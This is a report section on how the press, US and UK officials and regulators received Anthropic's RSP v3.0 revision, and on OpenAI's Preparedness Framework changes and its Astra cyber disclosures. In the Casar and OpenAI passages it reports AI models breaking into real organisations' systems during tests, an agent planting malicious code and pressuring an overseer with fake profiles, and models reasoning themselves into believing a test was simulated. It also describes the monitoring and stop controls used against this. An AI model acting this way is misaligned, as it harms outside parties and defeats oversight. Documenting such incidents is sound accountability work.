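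CNN's Duffy and Eadicicco also began with competition, writing in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Anthropic feared its old policy could hinder its ability to compete. The passages they quoted make a different argument, that the world would be less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. Further down, they reported that Kaplan attributed the change more to safety than to competition.

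The gaming and technology sites were blunter. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* described the news as unsurprising but "unnerving all the same". In *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, for Futurism, Landymore wrote that the new policy "flagrantly contradicts" the company's reason for existing. Landymore acknowledged that there might be "a kernel of truth" in Anthropic's reasoning, but asked why the company couldn't keep leading by example, since the political climate might change.

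Semafor ran only a short item. It quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to Oliver Habryka, Anthropic employees had used the same image for years to assure him that the policy bound the company.

Almost every report included Anthropic's explanation for the revisions. Among CNN, Bloomberg, The Hill, Semafor, Engadget, Futurism and PC Gamer, five quoted Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead", and the other two quoted Anthropic's written reasons. Of the seven, only Engadget quoted an outside expert on the policy, Painter, whose comments it took from TIME. CNN reported that AI researchers were applauding Anthropic, but for its stand against the Pentagon rather than for the policy.

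Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, took a harsher view. In a news report excerpted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argued that Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing chatbots, including ordinary errors. She described the revision as dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that the company was "open for business". She's right that the RSP leaves out everyday harms, as Anthropic has said since 2023. Her account of the motive is harder to assess, because the excerpt contains no evidence for it beyond the announcement.

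### Was the Pentagon the reason?

On the day v3.0 came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei at the Pentagon. Shapero reported that the department threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic accepted its terms by Friday. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies' work for national defence, or to name Anthropic a supply chain risk. The risk designation would have forced other military contractors to certify that they weren't using Claude. The dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy for customers, which barred mass surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement.

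Four outlets mentioned both the policy change and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in their headlines. CNN placed the change "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon", and Engadget "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* and Enterprise AI World's headline both used "amid". Bloomberg and The Hill mentioned the dispute lower down as a concurrent event, while Futurism wrote that the timing "can't be overlooked". Semafor and PC Gamer did not mention the dispute.

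An early version of CNN's story said it wasn't clear whether the revision was related to the meeting. In the updated version, Duffy and Eadicicco cited a source familiar with the matter who called them "separate and unrelated", but the headline still linked the two. The anonymous denial is weak evidence by itself, since the source may well have been speaking for Anthropic.

The history of the rewrite is better evidence of whether the meeting held the same day prompted it. TIME's "nearly a year" matches Holden Karnofsky's account that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Both accounts rely on people inside the company, but Karnofsky had already said publicly, in his November 2025 exchange with Habryka, that he would push for changes in the next version. Anthropic's board also had to approve the new text after consulting the Trust, so Anthropic can't have written it in response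 to the meeting.

The revision also didn't give Hegseth what he was asking for, which was for the military to be able to use Claude without the company's restrictions. Those restrictions are in the usage policy, while the RSP covers how Anthropic develops, tests and protects its models. According to CNN's source, Anthropic wasn't willing to give up its limits on surveillance and weapons, and they were still in place when it published v3.0.

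Engadget pointed out that neither Anthropic's announcement nor TIME's exclusive mentioned the Pentagon, which it called "the elephant in the room". None of the stories explains how Anthropic chose the publication date. Its dispute with the Pentagon had been building before that Tuesday, so it could have influenced the timing or some late decision about the text. But nobody reported any evidence that it did, and "in the wake of" implies a stronger connection than a shared date can support.

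Washington did affect the policy through its lack of federal AI rules, which Anthropic gave as part of its case for v3.0. This link to the government is much better supported than the meeting. In a sentence that Purnell quoted, the company complained that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Landymore linked this to Amodei's failed campaign for stronger regulation and to the Trump administration's attempt to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

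### What the reports got wrong

Engadget wrote that Anthropic was changing the RSP "to lower safety guardrails". Williams and Freund found that the company had lowered none of its existing protections and had weakened only its commitment to add stronger ones later. Bloomberg's wording, that Anthropic had "loosened its commitment to maintaining its guardrails", was no better, because Anthropic still promises to maintain its current guardrails whatever its rivals do. Both phrases make sense only if the promise to halt development counts as a guardrail, but a reader would more likely have pictured filters being switched off.

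The Pentagon story made this confusion worse. Reporters used "guardrails" and "safeguards" both for Anthropic's limits on military customers and for its rules on developing models. Someone who read that Hegseth had told the company to give up its safeguards and that it had loosened its guardrails the same day could easily conclude that it had given in.

CNN also called v3.0 a "nonbinding safety framework", and Enterprise AI World repeated the phrase. In v3.0, Anthropic describes only the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as nonbinding. Its promises to keep the ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports every three to six months are as firm as promises in a voluntary policy can be. Shapero made a similar but smaller mistake, writing that Anthropic would rely on nonbinding goals instead of hard commitments.

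Some reporters made the old promise sound stronger than it was. Engadget, Futurism and Enterprise AI World wrote that Anthropic had promised to stop unless it could "guarantee" its safety measures, and Semafor wrote that the company had to be "certain that AI would be safe". The policy required adequate safeguards, and until v3.0 Anthropic could use interim measures if the full ones weren't ready.

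Other errors favoured Anthropic by making v3.0 sound stricter than it is. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, a summary of another outlet's story, described much the same rule. But v3.0 doesn't require a rival to have released anything. Anthropic can go ahead unless it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and even then the promise to delay covers only "highly capable" models. Purnell was closer, writing that Anthropic wouldn't delay if it believed it lacked a significant lead.

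GigaLaw's summary also describes Anthropic as ending a practice of pausing work on dangerous models, when the company had dropped a promise to do so. According to Karnofsky, no model had yet clearly crossed a threshold that the company couldn't handle.

The remaining mistakes are small:

- CNN placed the revision a day after Hegseth's ultimatum, although the same article dates both to Tuesday.
- NDTV dated the announcement to Wednesday, February 25, perhaps because it was already Wednesday in India.
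- City AM's headline has Anthropic ditching its safety policy, when the company had replaced one version with another.
- PC Gamer called the new documents "Frontier Safety Framework updates", though it described them correctly a few paragraphs later.

### What the reports left out

Readers of the seven reports would have come away with quite different ideas of what Anthropic had put in the pause's place, and of how the Pentagon fitted in:

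| Report | Pentagon dispute | Roadmap and Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Eadicicco, CNN | In the headline, with a denial in the text | Both |
| Engadget | In the headline | Both |
| PC Gamer | Not mentioned | Both |
| Shapero, The Hill | Given as background | The goals only, without the Roadmap's name |
| Purnell, Bloomberg | Given as background | Neither |
| Landymore, Futurism | Presented as suspicious timing | Neither |
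| Semafor | Not mentioned | Neither |

Three of the seven reporters left out the Risk Reports. This was a serious gap, because the reports were Anthropic's main answer to the charge that it was becoming less accountable. A spokesperson made this argument on CNN, calling v3.0 the company's strongest policy yet on "public accountability and transparency". Readers of those three stories had no way to weigh that claim. The Risk Reports later became the source of much of the news about Anthropic's own safety failures.

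None of the seven mentioned the old competitor clause, which had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival moved ahead without similar ones. Bloomberg, City AM and GigaLaw all presented the condition about competitors as new, although *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had printed the narrow 2023 wording next to the much broader 2024 wording about sixteen months earlier, soon after v2.0 appeared. Without the clause, Anthropic appeared to have made an unconditional promise conditional in February. Williams and Freund argue that the promise had been conditional in principle all along. A reporter who knew this could have asked Anthropic why it had let people think otherwise.

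The seven reports also left out the 2024 and 2025 revisions and compared v3.0 with the 2023 policy. CNN described the policy being replaced as two years old, but v3.0 replaced v2.2, which was nine months old. PC Gamer quoted a 2023 statement about the pause without mentioning the changes made since. The closest CNN and Bloomberg came to mentioning the earlier changes was quoting a statement in which Anthropic said it had always expected to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy".

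None of the seven reports mentioned that Anthropic had dropped the rule treating a threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise, or that it had removed cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. Comparing v3.0 with v2.2 would have shown both changes. The report that quoted Khlaaf came closest to raising the cyber issue, since it mentioned that someone had recently used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government, but the excerpt doesn't connect that theft with the removal of cyberattacks from the policy.

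*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an item in the specialist AI Safety Newsletter, described v3.0 as part of a trend in which Anthropic and its rivals had gradually weakened their commitments as the profits at stake grew. Anthropic had indeed removed commitments repeatedly, but the item was less fair about the reasons, since it said the company had cited a need for more access to dangerous AI. The passage also didn't mention the rules that Anthropic had added along the way.

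## How did lawmakers and regulators respond?

Three members of Congress publicly criticised Anthropic in 2026 for retreating from its safety commitments. Two did so while writing mainly about other subjects, and the third quoted the 2023 pause promise without mentioning that Anthropic had withdrawn it. We found no comments from regulators on any version of the RSP.

The search for officials' comments on the revisions was limited. For the US, it consisted of one general web search, one news search and several searches for particular members of Congress. For the UK, it consisted of three web searches. It did not cover the EU, hearing transcripts or agency statements, and it did not target 2024 or 2025, so officials may well have commented on v2.0 or the two revisions of spring 2025. If they said nothing, that doesn't mean they approved, because most of the press had not reported what Anthropic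 removed.

### Three objections from Congress

Two days after v3.0 took effect, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, criticized the change. In her press release, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026), she called it "deeply troubling" that Anthropic was reportedly stepping back from key commitments under pressure from Pete Hegseth. The release's introduction was more careful, attributing the Pentagon's demands and the policy change to separate reports. The history of the rewrite doesn't support her link between the two. She also defended Anthropic for refusing to abandon "basic safety principles". Both her criticism and her defense could have been right, because the usage policy and the RSP are separate documents, but she didn't distinguish between them.

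On April 2, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, sent Dario Amodei a letter asking why Anthropic had rolled back some internal safety protocols. A leak of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had prompted the letter. It was the second such leak in just over a year. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) doesn't identify the protocols. AI Productivity's *Congressman Presses Anthropic on Claude Code Source Leak and Safety Rollbacks*, an article on a small technology site, says Gottheimer meant the removal of the pause. That is plausible, since no other RSP change had become general news. By coincidence, v3.1, in which Anthropic said it might still choose to pause, took effect the same day as the letter.

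Gottheimer also wanted Anthropic to do everything it could to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from training copies of Claude on its answers. Anthropic had dropped its rule on monitoring for such distillation attacks from the ASL-2 standard in October 2024. Axios doesn't report that he asked about that change, though it bore directly on his national security concern. In its quoted reply, Anthropic addressed only the leak, which it blamed on human error.

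Gottheimer had more success with a narrower request. In May, Anthropic loosened the non-disclosure agreements in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software. The agreements had stopped participants from warning others about serious vulnerabilities. The change followed another of his letters, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

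Senator Bernie Sanders made the most direct accusation in an August 10 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sanders (2026) accused them of "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" and told them to pause AI development. As evidence against Anthropic, he quoted the pause sentence from v1.0 but left out the words "implies that we", which made the promise sound a little firmer. He didn't mention that Anthropic had deleted the sentence in February. He could have made the stronger complaint that Anthropic withdrew the promise shortly before it might have had to keep it.

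Sanders said AI had reached the "critical threshold" at which the companies had promised to stop. He cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control, news that AI had created new viruses, and the CIA director's comparison of AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". None of these was a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Better evidence that Anthropic had crossed one wasn't public yet. The company published its second Risk Report four days later, and METR didn't say until November that it had plausibly crossed its AI research threshold by mid-July.

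### What Greg Casar asked, and what he got

The most detailed questions to Anthropic came from Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. On August 10, he and 21 other House members, including Foushee, sent Amodei 17 questions, many with several parts, but did not mention the RSP.

The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), concerned three incidents Anthropic had disclosed on July 30. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests run with an outside evaluator, Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected. The members also cited a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 had reportedly tried to slip malicious code into a public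 software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the project's overseer.

They asked for the logs, a timeline, the instructions given to the models, and the rules for reporting such incidents to the authorities. They also challenged Anthropic's classification of the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures. Anthropic said the models had believed the internet was simulated, but the evidence for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning, and Anthropic's earlier research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what actually drives a model's behaviour. So the members asked whether the company had examined the models' internal workings or rerun the tests under different conditions.

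Some of the questions overlapped with the RSP. The members asked which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of a future one. That is the main danger behind v3.4's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic promises to describe in every Risk Report how it monitors for it. If the members had cited that promise, they could have asked Anthropic to answer in the report it was about to publish.

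Anthropic replied on August 24, the deadline they had set. On September 2, Casar called the response "insufficient", and he told OpenAI the same about its reply to a similar letter. According to Casar (2026), Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. His main complaint was that it hadn't said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. He also wrote that Anthropic had not said whether it would guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, or whether it would keep pursuing recursive self-improvement before it had such protections.

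Casar found some of the new information in the reply troubling. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and went through 141,006 runs. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented these incidents, but Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could check that without the logs.

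Casar then asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished an independent review, as OpenAI had held its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards. Neither the old nor the new RSP would have required this. The pause in v2.2 depended on capability thresholds, and there were none for cyberattacks. Under v3.4, Anthropic must delay only in two scenarios that depend on its competitors. Two days before Casar's second letter, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also called for an industry-wide way to coordinate the pace of development.

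Casar set a new deadline of September 15. It's unclear whether Anthropic met it. In a letter, he had also asked the Speaker of the House to arrange open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

### What British officials said

The British government was interested in this kind of policy from the start. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) covers nine areas that ministers had asked about, beginning with responsible capability scaling. In the few later British statements found for this report, no one mentions a specific revision.

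In July 2025, about seven weeks after v2.2, a member of Parliament asked how the government would make sure companies kept the promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Technology minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

In Seoul, Anthropic and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. This is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic deleted from the RSP in v3.0, in February 2026. The company's page on its voluntary commitments still lists the Seoul promises next to the RSP. Anthropic could argue that it has replaced the limits rather than exceeded them, but an official who wanted to object to v3.0 could have cited a written agreement. No official seems to have done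 so.

On the day v3.0 took effect, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a written question in the House of Lords about keeping safety frameworks effective. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes her describing how the AI Security Institute finds weaknesses that developers then fix before release. About four weeks earlier, in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer had complained that leading AI companies "have repeatedly made safety pledges they have then failed to keep". The peer didn't name a company in that passage. In a letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after a recent AI incident. The committee also raised concern about a lobbying job at Anthropic for Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister who chairs a public research agency.

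### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, grew out of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing a broader bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

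New York's RAISE Act isn't due to take effect until January 2027, so it hasn't governed any RSP revision yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, and its rule on changed frameworks should be much the same as SB 53's.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign. Signatories must explain in a changelog how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days, though the public may get only a summary.

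| | RSP v3.4 | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a change | Public on or before the day it takes effect | Public within 30 days | AI Office within five business days |
| Stated reason | Not required, only a record of the differences | Required | Required |
| Outside enforcement | None | California attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act |

Anthropic's own rule is stricter than California's on timing but weaker on requiring reasons, which is where its past revisions fall short. Anthropic gave reasons for dropping the pause, but none for removing cyberattacks and nuclear weapons from v3.0 or for no longer promising to notify the US government about dangerous models. If SB 53 had covered the RSP, Anthropic would have had to justify every material change. The v2.1 change would have been a closer call. Anthropic did explain why it dropped the promise about the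 next level's tests, but only in the changelog at the back, and SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks clearly and conspicuously.

Even so, SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause. The law doesn't limit how much risk developers may take. It requires them to follow their published frameworks, but they can rewrite those frameworks as long as they explain the changes.

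The EU code goes further, allowing signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce those risks. This is closer to v2.2 than to v3.4, although each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Why the RSP can change without triggering these duties

Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which it published on December 19, 2025, two months before RSP v3.0. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic says that the FCF is its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP remains its voluntary policy and may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic can therefore revise the RSP without changing the FCF, in which case the 30-day rule doesn't apply.

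Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the FCF covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and the company's response to incidents. The FCF has therefore had a wider scope than the RSP since February.

The RSP and SB 53 also define catastrophe differently. In a footnote to v3.4, Anthropic says the RSP covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and that it uses the term in its plain sense, not any legal one. Under SB 53, a risk can qualify if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is a far lower bar than the example of a catastrophe Anthropic gave in 2023.

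On the other hand, the RSP includes promises that SB 53 doesn't require, such as justifying a decision to go ahead in a Risk Report and delaying development if the company has a clear lead. These promises are more ambitious than those in the FCF, but no official can enforce them. Nathan Calvin's complaint that the FCF lacks binding rules on internal use points to this weakness.

Anthropic has a fair reason for keeping the two documents separate. Since SB 53 makes a developer comply with its published framework, an ambitious goal there creates a legal risk, and a company with only one document would probably promise less in it. But the split undercuts something Anthropic said when it published the FCF. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the law ensures companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly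 later". That is true of the FCF but not of the pause or the old thresholds, which the law never covered.

SB 53 may still apply to the RSP in one way, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A knowingly false claim in a Risk Report could therefore break the law, but an openly announced policy change would not.

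### Washington pulls in two directions

None of the bills to regulate frontier AI before Congress in December 2026 has become law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical safety incidents and would create a senior Commerce Department post for AI security, according to CFO Dive.

Anthropic's conduct in Washington may not have matched its call for third parties to judge every frontier developer. In early October, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the Trump administration whether lobbying had weakened its AI rules. 李 reports in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, published on a Chinese financial news site, that the government's May draft would have required a 60-day evaluation of each frontier model, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users, and let officials block dangerous models. The senators cited press reports that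 executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, after which the scheme became voluntary. The senators didn't establish what Anthropic had objected to, and a company can favour regulation but dislike a particular draft. Still, a mandatory check on every developer is roughly what Anthropic had said it wanted in v3.0.

The same week, Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei with the opposite complaint. He told Amodei to stop being alarmist about AI, said it was contradictory to invite Americans to buy shares in a company that warned of human extinction, and argued that managing the risks didn't require a pause.

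## How were similar revisions at other AI developers received?

The closest comparison is OpenAI, which loosened several rules in its frontier safety framework in April 2025. Reporters and a former employee noticed the main changes within a day, whereas Anthropic's dropped promise about ASL-4 took 52 days to become public that same spring. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again because an unreleased model might have reached the framework's most dangerous level.

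Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have policies of this kind. The comparison below leaves them out because their revisions and the reactions to them have not yet been checked.

### What did OpenAI change in April 2025?

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after v1.0 of the RSP came out. OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical on four dangers, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

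The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first on April 15, 2025, and keeps only the top two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development.

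| Rule | December 2023 | April 2025 | Did OpenAI disclose the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Safeguards must bring its grade down to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | It stated the new rule but not the old one |
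| Rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Yes, most clearly in the announcement |
| Fine-tuned versions | Test versions trained further for each kind of misuse | Match the testing to the access attackers are likely to have | No |
| Timing of tests | As often as needed, including after effective compute doubles | Before release, and during development if the forecast risk justifies it | No |
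| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits, at intervals OpenAI sets | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | No |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | "Deprioritize" | Only in the changelog |

OpenAI said in the changelog that it had removed "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it was graded medium or lower.

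The developer had a better reason for no longer grading models with their safeguards on. It used to assign that grade by rerunning the same tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. A model that refuses test questions can look harmless even if a skilled attacker could get around the refusals. But a grade is easier for outsiders to check than whether a risk is "sufficiently" small. SaferAI had made much the same complaint about v2.0 of the RSP.

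OpenAI also changed its commitment on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In 2023 it promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, to see the worst an attacker could do with the model. Under the new text, testers still use a version that rarely refuses, but they otherwise choose methods based on the access they expect attackers to have. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will release. Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it too, whatever access OpenAI intended to give.

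OpenAI's clause about rivals has more conditions than its critics suggested. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is lowering them, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024 didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rivals.

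One undisclosed change made OpenAI's framework stricter. In 2023, a model reached the critical level for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, it only had to do so in many well-defended critical systems. A model could still also reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

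OpenAI's procedure for changing the rules is also looser than Anthropic's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or an appointee decides. The board can reverse the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's board has to approve a change first.

### Who noticed?

On the day of the release, Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing how persuasive its models were. It added that recent models had already reached "medium" in that category, one level below where the 2023 rules would have required stronger safeguards. The next day, Goldman and Kahn's Fortune story, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), led with persuasion and also covered the clause about rivals.

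Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change to fine-tuning, which OpenAI had left out of its announcement and its 12-item changelog. By the day after the release, he had written on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that nothing strictly required it to.

Goldman and Kahn found experts split over OpenAI's update. Several praised the company for publishing it, for its clearer risk categories and for its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was a mistake to downgrade deception when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, argued that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian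 governments.

An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended OpenAI's change. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than weapons or cyberattacks, so the company could reasonably handle it through its terms of service.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it doesn't fit the company's definition of severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion does fall outside that definition, but OpenAI had also just introduced the five criteria that a danger must meet to stay on the list. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected to the timing, saying it would be a troubling trend if companies dropped risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Anthropic later removed cyberattacks from the RSP in a similar way, but OpenAI at least gave reasons for dropping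 persuasion and for downgrading nuclear and radiological weapons to a research topic.

The clause about rivals drew the harshest comments. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which condemned Anthropic 19 months later, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

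Goldman and Kahn made the clause sound worse than it was by quoting OpenAI's sentence about adjusting its requirements without the conditions that follow it. The Decoder, a technology site, did mention that the overall risk must not increase. Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above medium. But the old limit applied to a model's grade after safeguards were taken into account. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model with good enough safeguards, but the revision changed how OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

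Officials' reactions to the 2025 revision have not been checked for this report. The Fortune story includes none, but it reports that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a similar change in a draft of the EU's code of practice, which made testing for disinformation voluntary.

### What happened when a model reached the Critical level?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in another model, Astra. The company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

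In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. It had already imposed a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It had also isolated its research systems more tightly and extended its monitoring, which now used roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored.

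The largest run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which matches the 2025 wording of the threshold. Under the 2023 wording, a model that fell short of "all software projects" might not have qualified by this route.

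OpenAI then released Astra broadly. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later extend them to defenders through an access programme. OpenAI didn't need the clause about rivals to release Astra, because the framework already allowed the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards. Goldman and Kahn had written that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model only if a rival had released one first.

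In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model". It reached that level without publishing an update. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A single news search found no replacement published by early December.

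This closely resembles Anthropic's broken schedule for ASL-4, except that OpenAI had only said what it expected, whereas Anthropic had made a commitment.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its rule on stopping development. For Critical hacking ability, the 2025 text required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On August 18 some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while many other jobs stayed paused. If the rule applied as soon as OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, a partial pause was probably not enough, unless the new security requirements counted as the Critical standard. If it applied only from the formal finding on September 1, OpenAI could say the safeguards were ready. Outsiders can't settle this from the framework, because its detailed appendices describe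 only the High standard.

Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have had to bring Astra's hacking grade down to medium before release. At that level a model makes attackers more productive, for example by saving more than half their time on key tasks, but can't do the work alone. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters behind those refusals, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't show that Astra would have failed the 2023 test.

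OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model wouldn't begin such attacks unless explicitly told to, and it did produce some evidence of this kind. In a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

### What did the November post add?

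OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is the fullest account so far of how the company's new rules work. It divides the rules into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, highlights two of OpenAI's research rules. Models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds. These rules followed a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, which OpenAI began after a research model gained limited internet access.

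These rules are in one way easier to check than the RSP's, because a stop can be timed against the 35-second figure. But OpenAI set them out in a blog post and has yet to revise the Preparedness Framework, which contains the thresholds and the halt rule. Anthropic did something similar in v3.0 when it moved much of the RSP's substance into its Roadmap. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

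Around the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and prove that their safeguards work before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Anthropic had given the same reason in February for dropping its pause. OpenAI had already paused alone twice, and said that the pause in training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position.

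### How did reporters cover the August announcement?

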